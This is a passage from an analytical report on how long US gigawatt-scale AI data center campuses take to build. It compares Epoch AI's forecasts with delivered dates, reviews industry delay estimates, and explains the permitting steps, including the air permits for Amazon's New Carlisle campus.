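Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, though they had fewer cars outside than the first two. Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 MW was operating at Abilene, enough for only two buildings, so Epoch estimates that buildings 3 and 4 started running on May 23. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch estimates that the last two were running by November 1.

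Counted from land clearing, the schedule works out as follows:

- First building, September 26, 2025: 483 days, or 15.9 months.
- Six buildings, September 10, 2026: 832 days, or 27.3 months.
- All eight buildings, November 1, 2026: 884 days, or 29 months.

At 147 MW of facility power per building, six buildings total 882 MW and seven total 1,029 MW. Abilene therefore needs seven buildings to reach a gigawatt, and there is no company date for the seventh. Epoch estimated November 1 because Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had in September 2025, and it assumed that Building 3 had started seven months later, in April. Epoch's own timeline now has Building 3 starting in late May, which moves the estimate to November 18, or 29.6 months. The difference is small, but an error in one building's date can carry over to the estimate for another.

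After Building 1 opened, Oracle and Crusoe added about 55 MW of IT power a month, nearly the same rate as Amazon at New Carlisle, while the power supply was still growing. A 200 MW substation was already large enough for the first two buildings, and a 1 GW substation was nearly complete in January 2026. According to Cleanview, the first 360 MW of gas turbines took 13 months to build, from December 2024 to January 2026, so they were finished about four months after Building 1 opened.

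### Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus campus is spread across a business park in New Albany, Ohio. It includes ordinary data centers, buildings that belong to the data-center companies QTS and Vantage, and 18 weatherproof tents, which Meta could put up much faster. Gas plants at the site are meant to power the tents.

Land clearing for the first two buildings began in April 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Building 1 was running by October 14, 2025, with 76 MW of IT power. An image from January 18, 2026, showed Buildings 2 to 6 with all their equipment in place and paved ground around them, so Epoch counts 368 MW from that date.

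The tents went up in two areas. In the south, Buildings 7 to 12 stand beside a gas plant called Socrates South, which had seven turbines in January and ten in March. At least five of the six tents looked structurally complete in May, but construction continued at the power plant. On August 31, infrared video from a drone showed warm roof vents on Buildings 7 to 10 and cold ones on Buildings 11 and 12. Turbines with 139 MW of the plant's 200 MW capacity were running, about the same share as the warm tents. The infrared video is the most direct evidence of operation at any of the six campuses because it shows heat from the computers, while an ordinary image shows only that a building looks finished.

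In the north, clearing for Buildings 16 to 20 was under way on June 1, 2025. All five had roofs by January 18, 2026. By the end of August all twelve northern tents looked complete, but none was running. The turbines at the Socrates North plant, which will power six of the tents, were installed by September 8 but not operating. The other six depend on a third plant, due in the third quarter of 2028.

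Epoch estimates that the tents without power at the end of August would use about 359 MW of IT power, while 471 MW was running across the whole campus. If the first northern tents began operating at the end of November 2026, as Epoch expected, they took 18 months from land clearing, two months longer than the solid-walled first building at Abilene. Meta may have put up some tents early on purpose, but any time it saved on the structures did not bring the computers into service sooner.

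### The two Fairwater campuses

QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville, Georgia, for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that land clearing began in April 2023 and that the first two buildings, with 321 MW of IT power, were running in October 2025. The second pair followed in June 2026. Two more shells are under construction on the campus, and if Microsoft is their tenant, Fairwater Atlanta could still pass 1 GW.

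Fairwater Wisconsin, in Mount Pleasant, has the best-documented opening date of the group because Microsoft itself gave it as April 16, 2026. A satellite image shows that work on the second phase paused in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* records that in May 2026 crews were regrading land they had already graded for an earlier design, to make room for nine new buildings. Epoch expects Building 2 in February 2027 and the nine others by May 2028, assuming two years for construction. It projects a total of 2,263 MW of IT power for the campus.

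### Hyperion and the later Stargate sites

Some buildings at Meta's Hyperion campus could be finished two years before their main power source is ready. By September 19, 2026, 21 months after land clearing began, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reported three complete buildings with cooling nearly installed, and several others that had roofs or nearly did. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, expects two gas plants beside the campus, with a combined capacity of 1,508 MW, to be running by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that all nine buildings will be operating by then at the latest, 48 months after land clearing began, though some may open sooner if Meta can get power from elsewhere.

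Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists six US Stargate sites besides Abilene. The one in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably have no more than 0.3 GW. The other five are gigawatt campuses, and none was running as of its latest published image.

| Site | Land clearing | Latest published state | Projected completion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Aug. 2025 | April 2026: steel going up on three buildings, roofing on one | Nov. 2028 | 39 |
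| Milam County, Texas | Sept. 2025 | March 2026: steel and roofing on the first building | End of 2028 | 39 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oct. 2025 | June 2026: structural work, no complete roofs | End of 2028 | 39 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Dec. 2025 | March 2026: groundwork for the first building | End of 2028 | 37 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Jan. 2026 | July 2026: two roofs about half complete | End of 2028 | 36 |

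The projected dates look alike mostly because Epoch AI knows little about these sites and prefers to be cautious. Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* takes the date in a stormwater permit and adds a year. *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* starts from December 2027, when the utility is due to provide full power, and allows for a one-year extension. The Port Washington date comes from an environmental analysis, according to *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

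Shackelford has the most detailed schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* takes each building's completion date from state filings and adds six months for commissioning and installation. On that basis, the first building would be running in August 2027, after 24.5 months, and the campus would pass 1 GW in spring 2028, after 31 or 32 months.

The building shells at Milam, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin, are so far going up about as fast as the first one at Abilene, which took about six months from land clearing. Port Washington had two half-finished roofs after less than seven months, and Milam had steel and roofing under way within six months.

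The New Mexico campus is the most doubtful case. It is to run entirely on fuel cells, without a grid connection, and Cleanview found no structures going up there as of April 2026. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that in September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice over energy delays. Such notices invoke events outside a party's control. Epoch's projection dates from July, so it does not account for the notice.

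Developers keep announcing larger sites. In August, SB Energy, the SoftBank company building the Milam campus, leased a 10 GW campus to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

### How far the dates can be trusted

Epoch's dates for land clearing are probably accurate to within a few weeks. Cleanview, which does its own satellite analysis, dates the start to June 2024 at Abilene and September 2025 in New Mexico, each within about a month of Epoch's date.

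Many of the operation dates are less certain because Epoch inferred them from the pace of other buildings. It dated Buildings 12 to 16 at New Carlisle by how long their neighbors had taken, and Buildings 7 and 8 at Abilene by comparison with Building 3. These buildings took the two campuses past 1 GW. Dates that assume later buildings match the pace of earlier ones cannot be used as evidence that the pace is typical. The solid dates are those with outside support from Microsoft (Wisconsin), Crusoe and Oracle (the first six buildings at Abilene), and infrared video (the southern tents at Prometheus).

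Epoch's default of 150 days from a finished roof to operation also looks short against its own records. At Abilene, Building 4 had a roof by September 26, 2025, and started operating around May 23, 2026, at least 239 days later. Building 11 at New Carlisle took at least 227 days and Building 16 at least 178, though their end dates are estimates. At Fairwater Wisconsin, the cooling units and generators of Building 1 already looked complete from above on September 26, 2025, but Microsoft did not start operating the building until 202 days later. Building 4 at Fairwater Atlanta is consistent with 150 days, since its roof was completed sometime between October and February and it opened in June. On this evidence, six to eight months is a safer assumption than five.

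That would also explain why Epoch has moved several of its estimates later, after counting buildings as running before they were. In mid-April 2026 it counted four buildings at Abilene as running, but Oracle's statement five days later supported only two. A version of its tracker from around June had Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle opening on June 21, four months earlier than its current estimate. The same version listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center on May 28, with computing power equal to 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch now estimates 419,000 for that date, behind New Carlisle's 686,000.

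Some current figures may also be forecasts whose dates have passed. Epoch AI's latest ranking lists Prometheus at 676 MW, exactly what Epoch AI projected in October for November 30. That figure could still be a forecast unless someone has since seen turbines running at Socrates North.

### The median of 2 to 2.5 years

Campuses so far have taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, a page last updated in July 2026. At that pace, the Milam site would be complete in about January 2028. Epoch added a year to its projection because it considers delays more likely than speedups and the base rate "still unproven."

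The caution is reasonable because, by Epoch's current dates, only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had passed 1 GW by that July, so the median must have relied partly on projections. Abilene has since become the third. Colossus 2 took up to 15.5 months, New Carlisle up to 25.5 and Abilene up to 29. Their median, just over two years, is within Epoch's range, but it leaves out slower campuses that have not yet reached 1 GW. Including Fairwater Wisconsin and Prometheus at their projected dates raises the median to 29 months, still within the range. If Hyperion and Fairwater Atlanta also count, it rises to between 43 and 48 months.

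The median that applies depends on the project. Meta did not clear the northern part of Prometheus until three years after the first part, and Microsoft changed its Wisconsin design midway. Neither project is a good guide for a developer who plans a gigawatt from the start and builds without a break. For that developer, 2 to 2.5 years is a fair estimate. Hyperion is harder to exclude because Meta planned it as a very large campus and has built it steadily, but the date it reaches a gigawatt still depends on power plants.

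The median also excludes projects that developers abandoned before construction, because Epoch lists a planned data center only once construction has started and completion looks likely. It leaves out the time before land clearing too. QTS's project in Fayetteville became public in August 2022, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025), eight months before the first earthwork that Epoch recorded. Fairwater Atlanta therefore took 38 months to reach first operation after the project became public, compared with 30 months after the first earthwork, and QTS must have begun looking for land even earlier.

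## How announced dates compare with what was delivered

Forecasts for the first gigawatt campuses have mostly been too early, even when the forecasters could see the buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 4, 2025) named five campuses that would probably reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. By Epoch's latest dates, three were two to four months late, and the other two will end 2026 below 1 GW.

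### Five forecasts and their outcomes

The table converts IT power to facility power at Epoch's usual overhead factors of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Latest date for 1 GW | IT power at that date | Facility power | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | 910 MW | 1.09 to 1.27 GW | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April 6 to June 15, 2026 | 490 MW, rising to 946 MW | At most 0.69 GW, rising to at least 1.14 GW | 2 to 4 months |
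| Abilene | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 (estimate) | 824 MW | 1.18 GW by Epoch's figure for the site | About 4 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 (projected) | 740 to 868 MW | 1.04 GW | 8 to 14 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | None projected | 636 MW | 0.76 to 0.89 GW | At least 8 months |

The choice of overhead factor matters most for Prometheus. With a factor of 1.3, the typical value in the original forecast, Epoch's projections show the campus reaching a gigawatt in April 2027, eleven months late.

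The recorded dates are approximate because Epoch AI updates a campus's entry only when a new image or document becomes available. A campus can therefore reach a gigawatt some weeks before the recorded date. At Abilene, the November 1 date is itself an estimate and may instead be too early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists the site's rise from 618 to 824 MW on exactly the predicted day, although the latest satellite image listed for the site dates from July. The campus was still short of a gigawatt on September 10, so it slipped by at least six weeks.

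Fairwater Atlanta missed its forecast partly because its size was overestimated. Epoch now estimates that its four buildings have 636 MW of IT power in total, so the site's total power would have to be 1.57 times its IT power to reach a gigawatt. The construction delay was probably about three months, from the forecast month to June, when the third and fourth buildings opened.

In April 2026 Epoch also stopped counting six buildings at Prometheus, after an industry expert said they did not have the AI role Epoch had assumed, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. That cut the campus's projected computing power from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. If electrical power fell in proportion, the six buildings had about 200 MW. Adding them back would still leave Prometheus below a gigawatt at the end of August, three months after the forecast date, because the gas plants for finished tents were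 not ready.

Each of the five campuses already had at least one building running when Epoch made its forecasts. Land, zoning and the first building shells were already in place, and the forecast errors came from the final stages of work. At the three campuses that reached a gigawatt, the remaining work took roughly one and a half to two times as long as forecast. Abilene, for example, was forecast to need about eight more months and took twelve.

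Epoch's estimate was closer for the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin, which it expected in March 2026 and Microsoft opened on April 16. But Epoch has moved its date for the whole campus from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

### Where "half delayed or canceled" came from

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published in February by the research firm Sightline Climate, estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year. This estimate grew into a stronger and often repeated claim that half of the US data centers planned for 2026 have been delayed or canceled. Sightline was tracking 777 projects of more than 50 MW, all announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, and a typical build takes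 12 to 18 months.

If none of that 11 GW opened in 2026, 69 percent of the year's capacity would be late. For Sightline's range to be correct, 3 to 6 GW of it would have to go from no visible construction to operation in about ten months. Sightline based the range mainly on 2025, when 26 percent of expected capacity was delayed and developers quietly pushed back the dates of another 10 percent of projects.

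As news outlets repeated the forecast, their wording became more certain. On the day of the report, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the data centers due in 2026 would open late or might never open. On April 1, a Bloomberg article about shortages of electrical parts cited Sightline's US figures of about 12 GW expected, with roughly a third of it under construction. Semafor (2026) relayed this as a report that nearly half of the year's projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled." The Tom's Hardware headline *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) then presented the forecast as something that had already happened.

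Cancellations made up very little of the original finding. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted nine canceled projects in its whole database. Sightline's analyst also told Axios that additions had reached a record in 2025 and were on course to beat it in 2026 (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

The sharpest criticism comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing database. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline's 5 GW figure is far too low, since the two largest cloud companies alone have more than that under construction on their own sites. They also say that most of the "delayed" capacity was never seriously planned for 2026. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, Data City, with 300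 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. Cloudburst planned 50 MW in 2026, the first phase of a 1.2 GW campus in Texas, but some public estimates count the whole campus as due that year.

The second criticism is persuasive because anyone can check its examples. The first depends on SemiAnalysis's unpublished satellite model. The firm says its forecast for 2026 changed in six months by only about 1 percent for the cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5 percent for rented ones. It offers this as evidence of its accuracy, but small changes show only that the forecast was stable.

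### Why the industry figures differ

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) uses facility-level schedules from the data company Aterio. In the past, about 72 percent of data centers due within four quarters opened on time. Goldman expects a lower share from now on, about 60 percent of the capacity due in the next year and about 50 percent over two years, because dates further off are less reliable. It says shortages of supplies and labor are the most common causes of delay. Developers also apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site, so some planned capacity duplicates other plans.

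A photo caption in Martucci (2026), *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, omits "on time" from Goldman's estimate, describing it as the share of planned capacity that will come online in the next two years. This changes the meaning, because a project due in June 2027 that opens that September would still come online within the two years but counts as a miss in Goldman's figure.

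The satellite-monitoring company SynMax tracked 138 US projects due in 2025, totaling 9 GW, and reported in April 2026 that builds had become faster, with a median five months shorter than in older planning models. SynMax doesn't publish the older figure, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from faster building and how much from a poor baseline. The median also excludes the fastest builds, such as Meta's tents, and the most delayed ones.

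According to the same SynMax report, nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 GW were originally due to open in 2026, but SynMax now considers only about 200 projects, totaling 10 GW, likely to open that year. This can be consistent with the previous finding, which covers projects that broke ground, because the announced total includes many that never did.

| Source | What it counts | Added in 2025 | Claimed for 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
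|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (Sightline) | Worldwide, over 50 MW, announced since 2024 | Nearly 6 GW | 16 GW | 8 to 11 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | US | 8.5 GW | Not given | About 13.6 GW |
| SynMax | US | About 11 GW | Over 30 GW | About 10 GW |

Goldman's 13.6 GW figure probably already allows for delays, although Goldman describes it as scheduled. It almost exactly equals the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW that Goldman forecasts for the rest of the year after allowing for delays.

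The sources disagree more about how much capacity developers promised than about how much they will build. SynMax's forecast of 10 GW is a third of the capacity it counts as promised, a shortfall of 67 percent. Measured against Sightline's count of 16 GW, the shortfall is 38 percent, which is within Sightline's range. Construction can also grow quickly even when many projects are delayed. If developers deliver everything they promised one year, then promise twice as much the next year and deliver 60 percent of it, they still build 20 percent more.

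Whether a campus counts as late also depends on whether it is judged by month or by year. All five of Epoch's campuses missed their target month, but three reached a gigawatt within the target calendar year. For a campus already under construction, it is more reasonable to expect a delay of some months than to give it only an even chance of opening at all.

### CoreWeave's site at Denton

Core Scientific has converted a former bitcoin-mining site in Denton, north of Dallas, into a 260 MW AI data center. The tenant is CoreWeave, which rents the AI chips there to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* dates the start of construction to November 2024.

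Core Scientific first planned to begin handing over capacity at its CoreWeave sites by mid-2025, then told investors to expect 250 MW by the end of that year. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the company attributed the delay to design changes for a new generation of Nvidia hardware and to permitting problems after it enlarged the Denton project, and later to weather and construction. They also suspect that a transformer exploded. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that summer rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete, delaying work by about 60 days.

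In November 2025, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, played down the company's data center delays. He told CNBC that everything in the quarter had gone to plan "except for one delay at a singular data center" (*CoreWeave CEO responds to data center delays as stock plunges*). He then corrected this to a single data center provider, and the interviewer noted delays at Core Scientific sites in three states.

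CoreWeave had more than 16,000 chips running at Denton by mid-January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). Epoch's data put the site at nearly its full size by June 30, six months after the end-of-2025 target. The weather accounts for only about two of those months. The rest must come from the other causes, but the companies have not said how much delay each one caused.

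### Oracle's sites for OpenAI

The delay at Abilene became public in April 2026, when Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating there. Epoch then moved its date for the last buildings from July to November. Oracle has not publicly explained the delay. In January, winter weather damaged the liquid cooling and shut down the computers for a few days, according to Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback* (2026), but that doesn't explain months of delay in other buildings.

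Oracle and OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to about 2 GW. Sightline blames disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. The companies replied that their agreement for 4.5 GW at other sites was unchanged. Epoch reports that Microsoft has since taken the adjacent 900 MW site, so the expansion was mostly transferred to a new tenant rather than cancelled.

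The New Mexico campus, known as Project Jupiter, has the widest spread of dates. On June 10, Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Epoch projects completion at the end of 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power until 2029, and they trace the delay step by step:

- The developers first applied to run the site on gas turbines. The state doubted that the plants could stay under the pollution limits in the applications, and it postponed its decision from April to July 2026.
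- In late April, Oracle withdrew the turbine plan and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas.
- The gas was to come through a new pipeline by August 15, 2026. In March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

The 2029 forecast assumes that the full review is completed and that nobody finds another source of power. Even so, Oracle's 2027 date looks hard to defend, because in September the company sent the developer a formal notice over energy delays.

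Some apparent delays only reflect different definitions of when a building is finished. Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford campus in Texas, promised the first building for late 2026, but Epoch points out that this is when the tenant receives the building, not when it is fully operational.

### Whether larger projects take longer

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that the growth of AI computing would soon slow because larger projects have longer lead times. Investors prefer to grow in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what each step earns before paying for the next, so longer construction times delay further investment. Epoch's best guess was that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in a company's computing power. On the trend at the time, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

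| Main task | Company's investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
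| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Much of the rise in this table comes from changes in the type of project, such as from renting chips to building a chip factory. Only the middle rows help show whether a larger data center takes longer to build than a smaller one. Epoch noted that developers build large campuses in phases, working on several buildings at once, and that the true effect might be as small as four extra months per tenfold increase.

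Epoch's estimate of two to three years for very large data centers has held up fairly well. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene each cost an estimated $31 billion to $36 billion by the time they passed a gigawatt. New Carlisle took 25.5 months from land clearing and Abilene took 29, though Epoch counts from the decision to build, which comes earlier. Colossus 2, which started with a warehouse, was faster.

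The evidence that size slows a project is weaker. Denton, with 262 MW, took about 20 months. New Carlisle took five or six months longer to pass a gigawatt, when it had 3.5 times as much power as Denton. That difference in time is close to what Epoch's rule predicts, but Colossus 2 was the largest of the three and took the least time. SynMax found no evidence that larger projects were slower among those due in 2025, but large campuses made up 94 percent of its sample, which left few small ones for comparison.

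The size of a campus affects how long it takes to finish. In November 2026, Epoch projected that Meta's Hyperion would reach 2,064 MW of IT power in the last quarter of 2029, about five years after land clearing began. Three weeks earlier, Epoch's ranking had listed the campus at 1,632 MW in 2028. The end date moved back as the plan grew, so the change doesn't mean the builder fell behind.

The predicted slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the size of the largest site, which by Epoch's count has kept doubling about every ten months, but Epoch's projections for the next year and a half do show one. The largest site in Epoch's latest list is Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, and Epoch projects that the largest in mid-2028 will be Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. At the earlier pace, the record would pass 4 GW by then. This is the best support so far for Epoch's 2025 argument, but it is a forecast, and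 it leaves out campuses that have not broken ground. A developer who cleared land in early 2027 and matched the pace of Colossus 2 could have a gigawatt running before Fairwater Wisconsin is complete.

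## Which permits a US campus needs and how long they take

Epoch made its forecasts for campuses that already had land, zoning and their first buildings. A developer starting with bare land first needs approvals from a city or county, a state environmental agency and sometimes a utility commission. Federal agencies usually play a small part, unless the project involves wetlands, federal land or federal money. Work on a campus that draws its power from the grid tends to start once local land-use approval comes through. A campus with its own gas plant may also have to wait for an air permit, which often takes a year or more.

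### The sequence of approvals

| Approval | Who decides | Trigger | Legal deadline | Observed time | Work allowed while pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special use | City council or county board | Zoning that doesn't allow data centers | Varies by state; 12 months in Virginia | 4 to 8 months in two cases, with other approvals | None for the new use |
| Site plan | Local planners | New buildings, roads and drainage | Varies by state and locality | No national count | Usually none |
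| Construction stormwater | State agency, or EPA in a few states | Disturbing an acre or more | 14-day wait under EPA's general permit | About two weeks after filing | No earthwork |
| Wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | Filling protected wetlands or streams | 45 days (general permit) or 60 days with exceptions (individual permit) | Much longer for complex cases | Often, work on dry ground |
| Minor-source air permit | State or local agency | Generators or turbines | Varies by state | 9 months at New Carlisle | Depends on state rules |
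| Major-source air permit | State or local agency, sometimes EPA | Potential emissions above a yearly threshold | One year from a complete application | Often a year or more | Clearing and grading; some shell work since 2025 |
| Building and electrical | Local building department | Each structure and its wiring | Varies by locality | No national count | Foundations, with an early permit |
| Power contract or new power plants | State utility commission | Special rates or plants built for the campus | Varies by state | 7 weeks to 10 months in two cases | Campus construction |

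Rezoning is a political decision, so the time it takes is hard to predict. The Mount Pleasant project went from public plans to permits in four months, and the Fayetteville project went from public plans to earthwork in eight. Both won approval, so these figures leave out projects that opponents stopped. Virginia's 12-month limit applies unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a campus outside city limits there can usually skip this step.

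After the zoning vote, planners check the layout of buildings, roads and drainage against the rules. The stormwater permit is often the last approval before land clearing. The builder usually writes an erosion-control plan, files a notice under a general permit and waits out a set period.

Wetland permits can take far longer, which gives developers a reason to choose dry sites. The Army Corps of Engineers has a general permit for commercial projects that destroy no more than half an acre of wetland, and work can normally start if the Corps has not responded within 45 days. Larger losses need an individual permit. In 2023 the Supreme Court limited federal protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters, so fewer sites now need either permit.

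The model code that most states use lets building departments allow crews to pour foundations before the full drawings are ready. Inspectors then visit at set stages, check the electrical work before the power goes on and issue a certificate of occupancy at the end. They can issue temporary certificates for parts of a project, which suits a campus that opens one building at a time.

Some state utility commissions approve power for a campus much faster than others. Michigan's commission approved the power contracts for the Saline Township campus in December 2025, seven weeks after the utility applied and without a full hearing. Louisiana's commission took about ten months to approve three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus, finishing in August 2025. Meta's crews had been clearing land there since December 2024, so the wait did not delay the start of construction.

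### Minor and major sources of air pollution

Nearly every large campus needs an air permit for its backup diesel generators, even if it has no power plant. State and local agencies issue most of these permits, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*.

The type of air permit depends on a site's potential to emit, the most it could release in a year at full capacity within any legally enforceable limits. Actual emissions can be far lower. For diesel generators, nitrogen oxides are usually the pollutants that matter most. The thresholds below, in US tons a year, come from the Clean Air Act. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a proposed rule, sets out the main ones.

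| Type of site | Threshold | What a site above it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Most sites, including data centers, where the air meets federal standards | 250 tons | Major-source construction permit |
| 28 listed kinds of plant, including large steam power plants, where the air meets standards | 100 tons | Major-source construction permit |
| Any site where ozone exceeds the standard | 100 tons, falling to 50, 25 or 10 as the problem gets worse | Major-source construction permit with stricter terms |
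| Any site | 100 tons, or less where the air is worse | Operating permit, known as Title V |

A developer who needs a major-source construction permit has to install the best available pollution controls and model the campus's effect on local air. The developer may also have to collect up to a year of air measurements before applying. Where the air already violates a standard, the controls must achieve the lowest feasible emissions, and the developer must get matching cuts from other polluters.

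In areas that meet air quality standards, the Clean Air Act gives the permitting agency one year to decide after the application is complete. Any measurements and most of the modeling come before that year starts. Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026), a law firm note, says the permitting process often takes a year or more.

### A worked example

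A 3 MW diesel generator running for 500 hours produces 1.5 million kilowatt-hours. If it emits 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, the total is 9 metric tons, or 9.9 US tons. Twenty-five such generators emit 248 US tons, and a 26th takes the site over the 250-ton threshold. Where the threshold is 50 tons, a sixth generator takes the site over it.

The 500 hours are a default assumption from 1995 EPA guidance, meant to represent a bad year of power cuts and maintenance. EPA recommends against counting all 8,760 hours in a year, because emergency generators don't run continuously. An agency can use another figure if, for example, the local record of power cuts supports it.

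A gigawatt campus needs 334 of these generators to back up its full load, and their potential emissions are about 3,300 tons, 13 times the 250-ton threshold. The developer can get below the threshold by accepting an enforceable limit. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* calls such a site a "synthetic minor source." If the developer limited only operating hours, each generator could run for less than 38 hours a year, including tests. Catalysts that remove 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides would cut the total to 331 tons, and each generator could then run for up to 377 hours a year.

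Federal engine rules separately limit emergency generators to 100 hours a year outside emergencies, with no limit during them, according to Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025). Under certain conditions, data centers can use up to 50 of those hours to ease demand on the grid. In 2026 the Energy Department issued orders allowing grid operators to call on data centers' generators during extreme heat, and EPA counts that running time as emergency use. A site's own tonnage limit can still restrict its generators more tightly.

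A campus that makes its own power has a much harder time staying below the threshold because its turbines run all year. To stay under 250 tons, a 1 GW gas plant running continuously would have to emit less than 0.026 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, about 1/230 of the rate assumed for the diesel generator.

### Amazon's permit at New Carlisle

Amazon's air permit for part of its New Carlisle campus took a little over nine months. Amazon applied to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management (IDEM) on April 19, 2024, for 234 diesel generators of 2.75 MW each and 14 smaller ones. IDEM's *Notice of Decision* (2025) records approval on January 28, 2025, 284 days later. That period had to include public comment on a draft and an EPA review of up to 45 days. The permit took effect immediately, and opponents had 30 days to appeal.

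IDEM calculated that, without restrictions, the site could emit 1,845 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permit limits the large generators to 220 tons in any 12 months. The smaller generators add about 29 tons, bringing the total to 249.37, just under the 250-ton threshold for a major-source construction permit. The site therefore did not need that permit, but it still needed a Title V operating permit because its total exceeded 100 tons.

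The figures are close to those in the worked example. Without the limit, each large generator would account for about 7.8 tons, or 5.1 grams per kilowatt-hour if IDEM assumed 500 hours. With the limit, each could run for only about 60 hours a year if its exhaust were untreated. Amazon fitted every large generator with a catalyst and a particle filter. The catalyst has to be hot to work, so the company must record how much fuel the generators burn below and above 572°F and calculate emissions from those records every month.

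IDEM also treated Amazon's two New Carlisle sites as separate sources, so each has its own 250-ton allowance. The sites are 0.87 miles apart, with other owners' land between them, and each has its own generators, fuel and staff. Together they would almost certainly have exceeded a single 250-ton allowance, since the first site alone used nearly all of its own.

Construction did not wait for the permit:

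| Date | Air permits | Construction, by Epoch's dates |
|---|---|---|
| February 9, 2024 | | Land clearing begins |
| April 19, 2024 | Amazon applies for the first site | |
| About January 2025 | | First seven buildings have roofs |
| January 28, 2025 | IDEM approves the first site | |
| May 1, 2025 | IDEM issues the second site's permit | |
| June 23, 2025 | | First seven buildings running (estimate) |

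Amazon began clearing land ten weeks before it applied for this permit, and seven buildings had roofs by about the time IDEM approved it. Anthropic's rule that a project generally needs every approval except the grid connection before construction can start was too strict here. The permit covers generators and their equipment, which is probably why the shells could go up first. A few more months of review might still have delayed the opening, since the first buildings were running about five months after approval.

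Amazon is following a similar order for its next 14 buildings. It applied for an air permit in May 2026, when work on the site was just starting, according to Epoch AI. If IDEM takes nine months again, it will decide in early 2027, about a year before Epoch expects those buildings to open. The number of generators has grown with the campus. Amazon said it had applied for 911 generators across the two sites, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*.

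IDEM remained involved after approval. In June 2026, it found that Amazon had installed two 1,600-kilowatt generators where it had approval for 1,500-kilowatt ones, and had started equipment without filing a required affidavit. Temperature sensors had also failed on four dates. IDEM took no legal action, according to WVPE (2026), a local public radio station. In September, IDEM opened a 30-day comment period on amending the second site's permit to cover two new generators and changes to existing ones, according to its *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026).

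### Limits set just below the threshold

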